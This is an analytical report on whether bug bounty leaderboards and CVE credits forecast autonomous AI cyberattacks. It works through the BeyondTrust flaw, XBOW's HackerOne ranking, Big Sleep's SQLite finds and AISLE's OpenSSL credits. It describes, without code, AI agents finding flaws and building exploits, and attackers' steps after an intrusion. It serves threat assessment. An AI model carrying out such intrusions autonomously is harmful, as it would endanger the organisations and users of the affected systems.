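# Bug bounty rankings and vulnerability credits as early signs of autonomous cyberattack capability

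## How vulnerability reports, credits and rankings are produced

Bug bounty rankings and vulnerability credits are public records of who found flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the software's owner did not intend, such as reading other people's files or running commands on a company's server. For decades, the flaws in these records were found by people using tools. In 2025, an AI system called XBOW reached the top of a ranking on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. AI developers have since begun to publish counts of the vulnerabilities their models find.

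Some people treat bug bounty rankings and vulnerability credits as an early sign that AI will soon carry out cyberattacks by itself. Attackers often get in through vulnerabilities, so a system that finds many of them can do at least part of what an attack requires. These records are also convenient evidence because they are public and dated, and someone other than the finder has usually checked the entries. Attacks are harder to study because victims often stay silent and can seldom tell whether AI did the work. How strongly the records support predictions about AI attacks depends on how the entries are produced.

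### One vulnerability, from discovery to public record

BeyondTrust sells software that lets support staff control computers remotely. In early 2026 the security company Hacktron found a flaw in it that let an attacker run commands on the server over the internet without logging in. Jaiswal and Pedhapati (2026), in *Pre-auth RCE in BeyondTrust*, attribute the discovery to Hacktron's AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out one step after another. The agents used variant analysis, which means looking for flaws similar to a known kind. According to Unit 42 (2026), the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, attackers had used a similar flaw in BeyondTrust's product in a campaign that reached the US Treasury in 2024.

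Fuzzing is another common way to find bugs. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and records which ones make it fail. Someone still has to work out whether an attacker could cause the crash and would gain anything by doing so. A vulnerability found by any method is a zero-day until the software's maintainers learn of it.

Hacktron reported the flaw to BeyondTrust's security team. Many organisations keep a standing channel for such reports. HackerOne's *VDP vs BBP* explains that a vulnerability disclosure programme (VDP) sets out how outsiders should report flaws, which systems they may test, and what legal protection they have. A bug bounty programme also pays for valid reports. HackerOne's *Bug Bounty vs. VDP* notes that VDPs often cover more systems but attract less attention, largely because they do not pay.

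The next step is triage, which means checking whether a report is real, new, in scope and serious. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, the company's staff try to reproduce the reported behaviour, close duplicates and out-of-scope reports, and set a severity before passing the report to engineers. Triage staff also have to reject AI slop, meaning plausible but worthless AI-written reports. A report can fail triage even though the bug is real. Under the definitions in HackerOne's *Report States*, a "duplicate" may be a genuine flaw that someone else reported first, or one of several submissions that a single fix resolves. An "informative" report may describe a risk that the organisation has decided to accept. In rare cases, a report can be moved into one of these categories after it has passed triage.

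A platform converts these outcomes into points under its own scoring rules and ranks reporters by their totals. A reporter's rank therefore depends on how many points others on the platform earned in the same period. Reporting a vulnerability directly to the software maker does not improve a reporter's rank.

BeyondTrust confirmed Hacktron's report on the day it arrived and patched its cloud customers' systems within two days. Customers who ran the software on their own machines had to install the update themselves unless they had subscribed to automatic updates. Jaiswal and Pedhapati counted about 8,500 such installations reachable from the internet.

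The flaw then needed a number in the CVE catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign these numbers. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the software's maker, gets the first opportunity to assign one. If the maker is not a CNA, it or the finder can apply to MITRE, a non-profit that acts as a CNA of last resort. BeyondTrust, which is a CNA, reserved CVE-2026-1731 on 31 January and published the entry on 6 February.

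The number of CVEs a discovery yields also depends on the rules and on the judgement of the CNA applying them. Flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate numbers. Fifty products that contain the same faulty code share one number, but if the same mistake was made separately in each product's code, each product should normally get its own. If a CNA cannot decide after a good-faith effort whether something is a vulnerability, it should err on the side of assigning a number.

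A CVE entry usually includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores from 4.0 count as medium, from 7.0 as high and from 9.0 as critical. BeyondTrust's flaw scored 9.9 under CVSS version 4.0, while *BeyondTrust OS Command Injection Vulnerability*, an advisory from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), gave 9.8 under version 3.1. Scores for the same flaw sometimes differ by more than this. At a forum on AI discovery that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Erick Galinkin of Nvidia warned that AI-assisted reports can inflate severity, particularly when a model produces a score without working through the criteria.

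The last element is the credit, a public statement of who or what found the vulnerability. It may appear in the CVE entry, the maker's advisory or a release note. The CVE Program's record format has an optional credits field with roles such as "finder", "reporter" and "tool", and CNAs may not put credits in the description. The CVE Program's entry for the BeyondTrust flaw, *CVE-2026-1731* (2026), has no credit and lists how the flaw was discovered as "UNKNOWN". Rapid7's *CVE-2026-1731* (2026) attributes the discovery to Hacktron and its AI-enabled analysis, so a count of AI discoveries based only on CVE entries would have missed it.

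### Bugs, exploits and intrusions

Finding a bug means showing that a flaw exists. Writing a working exploit means building an input or program that uses the flaw to achieve something. An intrusion is an operation against a particular victim, and the exploit is usually only the first step.

In the BeyondTrust case, different people did these three pieces of work. Hacktron found the flaw and withheld the technical details. According to Intel 471's *CVE-2026-1731* (2026), there were no reports of its use as a zero-day, but a demonstration exploit appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub four days after disclosure. On 11 February the monitoring company GreyNoise reported a rise in scanning for vulnerable systems. Two days later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), those with evidence of use in real attacks. Unit 42's investigators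 found that the attackers, once inside, created administrator accounts, installed backdoors, moved to other machines on the network and copied out databases. The attacks affected five countries and sectors from healthcare to legal services. The attackers also tried to hide their activity, in one case by restoring an administrator's original password after a minute.

A vulnerability credit shows none of that later work, not even whether the finder wrote an exploit, though AI systems can now write them. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview built an exploit for a flaw that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Real attacks follow only a small minority of finds. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery and confirmed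 that 14 of them had been exploited.

In vulnerability research, "autonomous" normally describes the search, and sometimes the checking and reporting as well, as with the system that its builders present in Unit 42's *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*. Jaiswal and Pedhapati call Hacktron's scans autonomous, yet the biographies on the same page credit the two of them with the BeyondTrust find. People at the company chose to scan business software and dealt with BeyondTrust afterwards. VulnCheck's *AI-assisted vulnerability discovery* (2026) describes a case where the AI only assisted. The researcher Naveen Sunkavally had Claude take a first pass through source code and found a flaw in ActiveMQ, a messaging program, that attackers later used. Across this range, a person typically still picks the targets, builds and pays for the system around the model, and decides what to disclose, and the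 software's maintainers accept or reject the result. An autonomous attack would require the AI to carry out the whole operation, from choosing a way in to the final theft or damage, without a person directing the steps and with defenders trying to stop it.

### What a leading indicator must do

A leading indicator changes before the thing it is supposed to predict. AI credits would be a leading indicator of autonomous attacks only if they rose early enough for someone to act. Public dates are a poor guide to whether they do, because credits appear only after triage, patching and agreed periods of secrecy. The CVE Program also cautions that the date on which a CNA reserved an identifier does not necessarily show when anyone discovered the flaw. Anthropic (2026), which runs a public dashboard of the vulnerabilities its models find, calls the number of patches "only a lagging indicator of progress"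 because patches take a long time to create.

To be an early sign of attack capability, credits would have to rise before the attacks do and because of the same underlying ability that makes the attacks possible. In the BeyondTrust case, an AI discovery preceded a wave of intrusions. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on 13 February, about two weeks after BeyondTrust had reserved an identifier for it. But the attackers moved after BeyondTrust had published an advisory and someone had posted an exploit, and the order of events could have been the same if a person had found the flaw.

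The remaining requirement is that false alarms be rare. If credits often jump and attacks don't change afterward, defenders learn little from another jump. The arithmetic behind a credit count shows that such jumps are easy to produce.

### What moves a count of AI credits

The steps from discovery to credit multiply together:

**AI credits = targets searched × bugs found per target × share reported × share accepted × share credited to AI**

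"Bugs found" here counts only real bugs, so a false report adds nothing. Only the second factor, bugs found per target, reflects skill, and it does so imperfectly because it also rises when the operator uses more computing time on each target or picks software that nobody has examined closely. The other factors reflect budgets, the time people have for writing and reading reports, programme rules, competition from other finders and habits of attribution.

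The number of public credits can rise sharply without any change in an AI system's skill, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in one year a system searches 100 targets and finds two bugs in each, or 200 in all. Its operators report half of them, and maintainers accept 80% of the reports, which leaves 80 bugs. Maintainers credit the AI for a quarter of those, so the public record shows 20 credits. The next year, the operators search 200 targets, and maintainers, now more used to crediting AI, do so for half of the accepted bugs. If the system still finds two bugs per target and the reporting and acceptance rates stay the same, the record shows 80 credits, four times as many as the year before.

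The opposite error is also possible, because credits can stay flat while skill rises. If the system's skill doubles from the first year's two bugs per target to four, it finds 400 bugs instead of 200. But if many of the bounty programmes that took the operators' reports also close, and the share of bugs reported falls from 50% to 25%, the record still shows 20 credits.

| Factor (invented figures) | First year | Wider search, more crediting | Better skill, closed programmes |
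|---|---|---|---|
| Targets searched | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Bugs found per target | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Share reported | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Share accepted | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Share credited to AI | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| **AI credits** | **20** | **80** | **20** |

Figures for most of these factors are rare. Anthropic's dashboard comes closest to providing them for open-source software. By 2 November 2026, its Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers in 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, including 3,225 that Anthropic sent without outside review, and had patched 629 of the flaws. The effort had produced 230 CVE entries, roughly one for every 165 candidates, and 503 GitHub security advisories, some for the same findings.

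Weak findings do not explain most of that shrinkage, since the firms judged 94% of what they reviewed to be real, although that share includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic names human triage as the "rate limiting step". The totals also need some caution. VulnCheck's *Anthropic Glasswing receipts* compared an earlier version of the dashboard, which showed 421 patched findings, with Anthropic's own itemised ledger, which listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that the company lowered three of its totals in November after discovering that many reported findings were duplicates of its other findings.

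Earlier figures from the same dashboard allow a rough test of the formula. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces the dashboard's figures for 22 May, which show 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in 281 projects. By November the number of reports had grown to 3.2 times its May level and the number of projects to 2.4 times. Reports per project therefore rose by about a third, from 5.7 to 7.5, and most of the growth came from covering more software. The number of reports per project also depends on how many candidates the reviewers had time to check and how many Anthropic chose to send unchecked, so its rise is not a clean measure of skill.

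## XBOW at the top of the HackerOne rankings in 2025

XBOW is a start-up that sells automated penetration testing, which means attacking a customer's systems with permission to find their weaknesses. Its product, also called XBOW, is an AI agent that attacks websites. In June 2025 the company announced in *The Road to Top 1* that the agent had taken first place on HackerOne's US leaderboard. According to *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), an essay by someone building a company in the same field, the national press covered the news and many observers took it as a sign that human hacking was ending.

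HackerOne's many leaderboards do not all measure the same thing. In *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins confirmed that XBOW led the US leaderboard "measured by reputation", the platform's running total of points.

### How HackerOne ranks researchers

A new account starts with 100 points. Under the current rules in HackerOne's *Reputation*, each report then adds or removes points depending on the organisation's decision, and a bounty adds more.

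| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Triaged or resolved | +7 |
| Duplicate of a resolved report, sent before that report became public | +2 |
| Informative | 0 |
| Not applicable, closed by the reporter | 0 |
| Not applicable, closed by the organisation | −5 |
| Spam | −10 |
| Bounty, depending on its relative size | +10 to +50 |

HackerOne awards the seven points when an organisation triages a report, before it has fixed anything. HackerOne takes them back if the organisation later closes the report in any state other than resolved. A researcher therefore keeps the points for a report that the organisation triages and then leaves open. Reports to unpaid VDPs can also earn reputation, except on HackerOne's Essential VDP tier.

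Bounty points depend on how a payment compares with the programme's average. A payment at least one standard deviation above the average earns 50 points, any other payment above the average earns 25, one slightly below it earns 15, and one far below it earns 10. A $500 payment could earn 50 points in a programme that usually pays little and 10 in one that usually pays much more.

Because reputation is a total, a researcher can raise it by sending more reports of the same quality. HackerOne acknowledged in *Expanding Reputation* that the system "occasionally obscured quality over quantity", and it added two averages, Signal and Impact. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* defines Signal as average reputation per report, from −10 to 7. Impact is average reputation per bounty, from 0 to 50, and covers only programmes that pay. Signal leaves out duplicates and informative reports, so someone with ten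 accepted reports and a hundred informative ones would still have the maximum Signal of 7.

According to HackerOne's *Leaderboards*, visitors can filter the boards by period and by programme type (paid, unpaid or both). One board counts only points from high and critical reports, and others cover particular kinds of flaw. The country boards include only researchers who choose to list a country in their profile.

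HackerOne also has a separate board for the last 90 days, which multiplies a researcher's reputation by their percentiles for Signal and Impact, according to its *90-Day Leaderboard*. Suppose two researchers are both at the 90th percentile for Signal. One has 3,000 reputation points and is at the 30th percentile for Impact, while the other has 1,500 points and is at the 80th. The second would rank higher, with a score of 1,080 against 810, although the first would be well ahead on the US reputation board that XBOW led.

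### How XBOW chose targets and checked its findings

XBOW first tested its agent on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles that are solved by retrieving a hidden piece of data. It then built 104 test scenarios of its own, according to Waisman's *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025). After that, the agent looked for unknown flaws in open-source web applications, with access to their source code. XBOW moved to HackerOne next because the agent would have to attack companies' live systems from outside, without seeing the code.

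HackerOne's programmes list hundreds of thousands of potential targets, more than a start-up could afford to test. XBOW used language models and some manual work to turn each programme's rules into a list of permitted web addresses. One programme that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW. The company's software then added related addresses to the list and scored each site on signs such as firewalls, login forms, the number of reachable pages and the technology behind the site.

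Large companies often run several copies of the same site, for instance to test changes. A flaw in one copy probably exists in the others too, so XBOW grouped sites with similar text or screenshots and concentrated on the distinct ones. This saved computing time and avoided some easy repeat findings that would have inflated the number of reports.

XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that a person gives the agent a web address and perhaps login details, and it then looks for exploits by itself (*Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*). The company limited the time for each task. If the agent needed more than 100 attempts, the company's engineers took that as a reason to adjust the system.

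Language models often report flaws that do not exist, so XBOW built separate software, called validators, to test each finding. In cross-site scripting, for example, an attacker gets a website to run the attacker's code in another visitor's browser. XBOW's validator for this flaw opened the site in an automated browser and checked whether the code had run. Some validators relied on a language model, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who led the work on XBOW, argued for fixed tests wherever possible. NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes him as warning an audience "not to trust language models" when they report a vulnerability. De Moor put the false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

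Finally, XBOW's security staff reviewed every finding before submission, as HackerOne required. In February 2025, HackerOne introduced rules for AI "hackbots", which Prins set out in *Welcome, Hackbots*. The rules did not allow hackbots to operate fully autonomously "yet" and required human experts to confirm each finding.

XBOW's statement that its product "requires no human input" fits the attack on a single site, which is the part most relevant to autonomous hacking. But people helped choose the targets and approved the reports. XBOW did not publish how many findings its staff discarded, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the acceptance rate came from the agent and its validators and how much from the reviewers.

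### What happened to the reports

XBOW said that it had submitted nearly 1,060 vulnerabilities and gave this account of them in June 2025:

| State of the report | Number |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged | 303 |
| New | 33 |
| Pending review | 125 |
| Duplicate | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| **Total** | **1,044** |

Organisations had accepted 433 of XBOW's reports, counting both resolved and triaged ones, and had not yet decided on 158. They accepted 49% of the 886 reports they had decided on, which is the better guide to how much new information they received. Excluding duplicates, which may describe real flaws, they accepted 64%, which is the better guide to how often XBOW was right.

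Even 64% may understate XBOW's accuracy. The company said that many of the reports marked "informative" concerned flaws in other firms' products or types of flaw that a programme had chosen to exclude. A commenter in the discussion *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*, on the forum Hacker News, pointed out that Walt Disney had accepted 22 of the 24 XBOW reports it had closed, while AT&T had accepted 3 of 43. XBOW's skill is unlikely to differ that much between two companies, so programme rules and other people's earlier reports of the same flaws probably explain a good part of the gap.

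However, "accepted" overstates the status of many of the 433 reports. HackerOne defines a triaged report as one that the organisation has evaluated and is fixing, but XBOW said that most of its 303 triaged reports came from VDPs that had acknowledged the issue without resolving it. Organisations had confirmed a fix for only 130 reports, or 15% of those they had decided on.

XBOW also wrote that it had reported "thousands" of validated vulnerabilities and that programme owners had confirmed every submission as real. These statements do not fit the table, which shows about a thousand reports, including 245 that organisations or XBOW itself had closed as informative or not applicable. NYU Tandon gave a total of 285 vulnerabilities, which matches none of XBOW's figures.

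XBOW's severity figures include reports that organisations had not accepted. XBOW reported that programme owners had rated its submissions from the previous 90 days as 54 critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low. These total 885, more than twice the number of reports that organisations had accepted since the project began, so at least 452 of them must have been duplicates, rejected or still undecided. The accepted reports could have been more or less severe overall than these figures suggest.

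### Volume and easily checked bugs

Critics said that XBOW had won by finding large numbers of simple flaws. Prins told CyberScoop that some hackers make a living from many small bugs while others look for a few critical ones, and that XBOW resembled the first group. Prins said such tools "excel in volume", but not yet in business impact, and gave the example of a loophole in a company's workflow, which an AI can recognise only if it understands the workflow's purpose.

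Amélie Koran, who has worked on security for Walmart and the US government, looked at the badges on XBOW's profile and saw mostly flaws that automated tools can find, such as data leaks and cross-site scripting. Casey Ellis, who founded HackerOne's rival Bugcrowd, said that the flaws systems like XBOW find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and to confirm with a program.

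De Moor denied that XBOW's finds were simple and promised to publish harder examples. In July 2025 XBOW described how its agent had used a flaw that returned no visible output to read a server's files one byte at a time. Another write-up covered a database attack that the agent discovered while trying to get around a website's country restrictions. These cases show that the agent could do more than run a checklist, but because XBOW chose which ones to publish, they don't show what kind of bug earned most of the agent's points.

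XBOW's earlier record shows more clearly how volume contributed to its ranking. By the time HackerOne published its hackbot rules in February 2025, XBOW had sent 65 reports since September, including 20 that it called critical, and had reached 11th place in the United States. It sent nearly a thousand more reports to get from 11th to first. In the 90 days before the June announcement, only 6% of the rated reports were critical, compared with 31% of the first 65. This drop suggests that the later reports were less serious on average, though the real drop could be smaller because XBOW may have assigned the early ratings itself.

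CyberScoop also reported that XBOW had a "reputation score of around 17", which Prins took to mean that it focused on low- and medium-severity bugs. The figure must be XBOW's Impact, the average number of points per bounty, because a new account already has 100 reputation points and gains 7 for each accepted report, while Signal has a maximum of 7. An average of 17 would result if, for example, four in five of XBOW's bounties earned 15 points and the rest earned 25, so most of its bounties were probably at or below the average for the programme that paid them. But Impact excludes VDPs, which received most of XBOW's triaged reports, so the figure covers only the paid part of its record.

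Most of XBOW's reputation points probably came from the number of its accepted reports rather than from bounties. If the usual seven points applied throughout, its 433 accepted reports earned it about 3,000 points. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* puts XBOW's bounties at less than $40,000 in about two years. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) gives an average bounty of $1,090 on the platform for the year to June 2025. At that rate, $40,000 amounts to about 37 bounties, or some 620 points. XBOW may have received smaller and more numerous payments, which would raise its points from bounties.

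The evidence that XBOW's bugs were mostly of one easily checked type is also fairly strong, though second-hand. *Be skeptical* cites a colleague of its author who used the leaderboard's category filter at the time and found that cross-site scripting (XSS) had earned 90% of XBOW's score. The essay's author had a commercial interest in the comparison, but Dolan-Gavitt, from XBOW's side, conceded part of the point in the Hacker News discussion, which the site frontpage reproduces. He wrote that "there were definitely a lot of XSS" and explained that it is a very common vulnerability. However, XSS accounted for only about 16% of all valid reports on HackerOne in the year to June 2025, or 13,197 reports.

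The critics' case is weaker on severity. A third of XBOW's rated submissions were high or critical, compared with 28% of valid reports across HackerOne (23,700 of 84,900). The comparison is imperfect because XBOW's figure includes reports that organisations did not accept. Still, XBOW's mix of severities looks ordinary for the platform, and it would be wrong to conclude that it climbed the rankings by reporting unusually trivial bugs.

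Flaws that are easy to check can also be dangerous. In HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, Prins's list of the flaw types that hackbots find reliably includes remote code execution, which the BeyondTrust flaw allowed. An attacking agent would benefit from the same clear feedback that XBOW's validators provided, because it could tell without human help whether an exploit had worked. XBOW's record is therefore some evidence of an ability that attackers would want, although its first place on the leaderboard made that ability look broader than it was.

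VDPs also attract less attention than paid programmes, so they are likely to contain many simple flaws that nobody has reported, as one commenter on Hacker News observed. XBOW did face some competition, since 23% of its decided reports were duplicates. But a good part of its points came from programmes where the best-paid researchers had little reason to compete.

### A funded company against individuals

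XBOW could afford to look for bugs that were not worth a freelancer's time. De Moor told CyberScoop that the agent had so far earned less in bounties than it cost to run, because it needed a lot of computing power. The company had just raised a large round of investment, and a high rank was useful publicity for a product it sold to businesses.

In the year to June 2025, the average researcher in HackerOne's data earned $39,500 on the platform, the median researcher earned $13,800, and the top earner made more than $1 million. XBOW's total earnings over about two years were no higher than the average researcher's in that one year. XBOW showed that an AI system could find hundreds of valid flaws in live websites, but it was running at a loss in mid-2025 and had not shown that this could be done cheaply. The finances would be different for an attacker, because a break-in can bring in far more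 than a bounty. De Moor also expected costs to fall.

Human researchers complained about competing with a company, and HackerOne changed its leaderboards in the summer of 2025. It now ranks individuals separately from "collectives", which include companies and groups that work together. Prins said the reason was that XBOW was "not just one person" and had several people and venture funding behind it. Prins added that AI was not what set XBOW apart, since many hackers used it.

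The change made the contest fairer but did not make it a better measure of AI. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 67% of researchers said they used AI or automation tools to speed up their work. The board for individuals therefore includes much AI-assisted work, and a collective can be a team of people. Neither board shows how each report was produced, which someone tracking AI's progress would need to know.

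In August 2025 Waisman, XBOW's head of security, announced that the agent had also ranked first worldwide for the second quarter, without specifying whether this was on the new board for collectives or on one that ranked everybody. Waisman also said that XBOW would stop trying to climb the rankings and concentrate on testing customers' software before release, but would stay on HackerOne to try out experimental features.

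XBOW's rank after that date is weak evidence of its ability, because the change of strategy would lower the rank even if the agent kept improving. Commercial needs also affected the timing of the climb, which lasted as long as XBOW needed a public demonstration.

### Automated entrants since August 2025

No other automated system has had a comparable effect on the rankings, although AI models have improved considerably. The *Be skeptical* essay reported in early 2026 that mostly the same freelancers as before topped the bug bounty boards. Many of them used AI, but the author's impression was that they still did most of the difficult work themselves. The author took this as evidence that XBOW's first place had never meant what people thought it did. It may also be that companies with good systems, like XBOW before them, found better uses for them than collecting points.

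At least one other company has claimed a similar success. In a press release, *AI Penetration Testing Tool HACKBOX.AI Secures First Place in HackerOne's Q4 Rankings* (2026), a Singaporean firm announced that its automated tester had come first in the "monthly overall rankings" for the fourth quarter of 2025, soon after joining the platform. The company did not give the number of reports, their acceptance rate or a breakdown by severity, and it did not explain how a monthly ranking could cover a quarter. The claim is compatible with the essay's account if HACKBOX.AI led the board for collectives and freelancers led the one for individuals. Without figures like those XBOW published, the claim adds little to what is known about AI's abilities.

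The score has also become harder to compare with that of 2025. In *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, Sprague (2026), HackerOne's CEO, wrote that the company now gives priority in triage to researchers with a record of valid and original reports, one of several later limits on mass submission. A newcomer that sent in a thousand reports would now probably wait longer for its points. In a November 2026 interview, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Sprague said that AI was good at finding familiar types of bug at scale but less reliable where a flaw depended on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Prins had said something similar more than a year earlier. HackerOne relies on human researchers for its income, which gives it a reason to stress their strengths, but Sprague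 declined to predict how long their advantage would last.

A smaller project found many vulnerabilities without putting a new name at the top of a leaderboard. Joseph Thacker and a partner known as JD spent five months building a hackbot. It found 126 vulnerabilities, 88 of them high or critical, according to a July 2026 summary by PentesterLab (2026), a security training company. Organisations had accepted or were still considering 77, marked 35 as duplicates, and closed 14 as informative or not applicable.

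| | XBOW, June 2025 | Thacker and JD, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with a listed outcome | 1,044 | 126 |
| High or critical | 33% of those rated | 70% |
| Accepted, with duplicates included | 49% of those decided | up to 61% |
| Accepted, with duplicates left out | 64% of those decided | up to 85% |

The later acceptance figures are upper limits because some of the 77 reports were still in triage. Thacker and JD also had to filter the system's findings heavily to reach those figures. About 80% of the raw findings were false, and a second agent assigned to disprove them reduced that share only to about 60%.

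The biggest improvement came from keeping the system logged in to websites. At one stage, 80% of its language-model usage went to trying to log in. Its builders set aside a physical computer to keep the logged-in sessions open, which let the agents reach the parts of a site that only logged-in users see. There they found broken access controls, including cases where a user could open someone else's records by changing an identifier in a request. HackerOne's 2025 report had named this type of flaw as one that hackbots would probably learn to find at scale later.

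On the reputation board, 77 accepted reports would earn 539 points before bounties, less than a fifth of what XBOW's 433 would earn. Points from large bounties for serious flaws could make up much of the difference, but only in programmes that pay.

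## AI credits in SQLite and OpenSSL

XBOW earned many of its points in unpaid programmes that attracted few skilled competitors, but other AI systems have found vulnerabilities in software that experts have examined for decades. Two of the best-known examples are SQLite, a database engine built into many other programs, and OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on.

A credit from SQLite or OpenSSL should be better evidence of skill than one from an obscure project. People and fuzzers have had years to remove the easy bugs, so the rest are presumably harder to find. The maintainers also reject weak reports. Under OpenSSL's *Security Policy*, a flaw does not count as a vulnerability if, for example, it only crashes the command-line tool or an attacker would have to tamper with the hardware. OpenSSL may still fix such a flaw but will not assign it a CVE number.

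This argument assumes that people had closely examined the particular code where the AI found a bug, which is doubtful in several of the best-known cases.

### Big Sleep's first find in SQLite

Big Sleep is an AI agent that Google DeepMind built with Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers. In November 2024, Project Zero announced that the agent had found a flaw in SQLite the month before. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. Memory-safety flaws make a program read or write memory it should not touch.

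The agent searched SQLite using variant analysis, as Hacktron's agents later did with BeyondTrust. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones by hand and gave the agent the rest. For each change, the agent had to search the current code for related problems that nobody had fixed. The team thought this suited language models better than an open-ended search because it gave the models a concrete theory to start from.

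In the successful run, the agent used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro and started from a change to how SQLite plans certain queries. It read the relevant functions and adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension missing from the team's copy of SQLite. The agent looked for a built-in substitute and chose generate_series, which produces a sequence of numbers as a table. It then wrote a query that crashed the program. The bug was only loosely related to the original change, which Project Zero said is also common when people do this work. The agent worked out the cause of the crash and wrote a summary that was almost ready to send to SQLite's developers.

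SQLite normally identifies a column by a number from zero upwards, but it uses −1 to mean the row's internal identifier. One function behind generate_series did not handle −1, so a one-line query for a particular row could make SQLite write just before the start of a block of memory and corrupt an address it was about to use. Project Zero considered this likely to be exploitable, but it published a query that crashes the program rather than a working exploit. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before the flaw had reached an official release.

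Fuzzing had missed the flaw even though a short query could trigger it. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested SQLite without the generate_series extension, and another fuzzing set-up used an older version of the function that did not have the bug. Project Zero then ran AFL, a well-known fuzzer, on the vulnerable version for 150 CPU-hours and did not find the flaw. AFL is poorly suited to database queries because most of the inputs it generates are invalid and SQLite rejects them immediately. The team thought that a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably be at least as effective as its agent.

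SQLite had been fuzzed for years, but this version of this function had not. The find is good evidence that the agent could form a theory about unfamiliar code, test it and recover from a failed attempt. It is weaker evidence that the agent could beat the best existing methods on code that those methods had thoroughly covered.

### Big Sleep's later finds

In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. According to Techzine, the flaw had a CVSS score of 7.2 and let a malicious query read memory outside an array. Google's threat intelligence staff had noticed the preparations but could not identify the flaw until Big Sleep found it. Google Cloud believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly stop such an attack.

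This case is unusually relevant to real attacks because attackers had judged the flaw worth using. However, the intelligence gave Big Sleep a lead, and Google would not explain how the agent had used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the work the agent did. The attackers had also found the flaw first, so the credit came too late to warn of the threat.

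The following month, Google said it had reported the first 20 vulnerabilities found with Big Sleep. Deccan Chronicle's *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software* names the image editor ImageMagick and the video library FFmpeg among the affected projects. *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that the agent found and reproduced the flaws by itself before people verified them.

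Google says Big Sleep has since found bugs in Chrome's graphics code and in V8, the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. In early 2026, Chrome's security team built a new agent system, also based on Gemini, to search more of the browser. By July, Google had fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, as Paganini reported in *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (2026). Experts have examined Chrome closely too, but Google itself ran the search, judged the findings and fixed the bugs. An OpenSSL credit has the advantage that people outside the AI company decided whether the finding counted.

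### AISLE's 12 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL

The start-up AISLE sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. By late October 2025, it had found three of the four OpenSSL flaws that had received CVE numbers that year, as its founder Stanislav Fort wrote in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025* (2025).

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL announced 12 more flaws. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) credits AISLE staff with reporting all 12. A researcher at another company, Metadust, independently reported one of them, CVE-2025-11187, about a month after AISLE. Ten of the 12 have 2025 CVE numbers, which brought AISLE's total to 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with numbers from that year.

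In the table, PKCS#12 is a file format for storing private keys, and PKCS#7 is an old format for signed messages.

| CVE | Severity | Flaw | AISLE patch used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-15467 | High | An encrypted message can overflow memory and may let an attacker run code | No |
| CVE-2025-11187 | Moderate | A malformed PKCS#12 file can overflow memory and may let an attacker run code | No |
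| CVE-2025-15468 | Low | An unknown cipher can crash some programs that use the QUIC network protocol | Yes |
| CVE-2025-15469 | Low | The command-line tool may sign or check only the first 16 MB of a file | No |
| CVE-2025-66199 | Low | A compressed certificate can tie up about 22 MiB of memory per connection | Yes |
| CVE-2025-68160 | Low | A rarely used output filter can corrupt memory | Yes |
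| CVE-2025-69418 | Low | One encryption mode can leave up to 15 bytes of a message unprotected | Yes |
| CVE-2025-69419 | Low | A malformed PKCS#12 file can write one byte outside its buffer | No |
| CVE-2025-69420 | Low | A malformed time-stamp response can crash a program | No |
| CVE-2025-69421 | Low | A malformed PKCS#12 file can crash a program | Yes |
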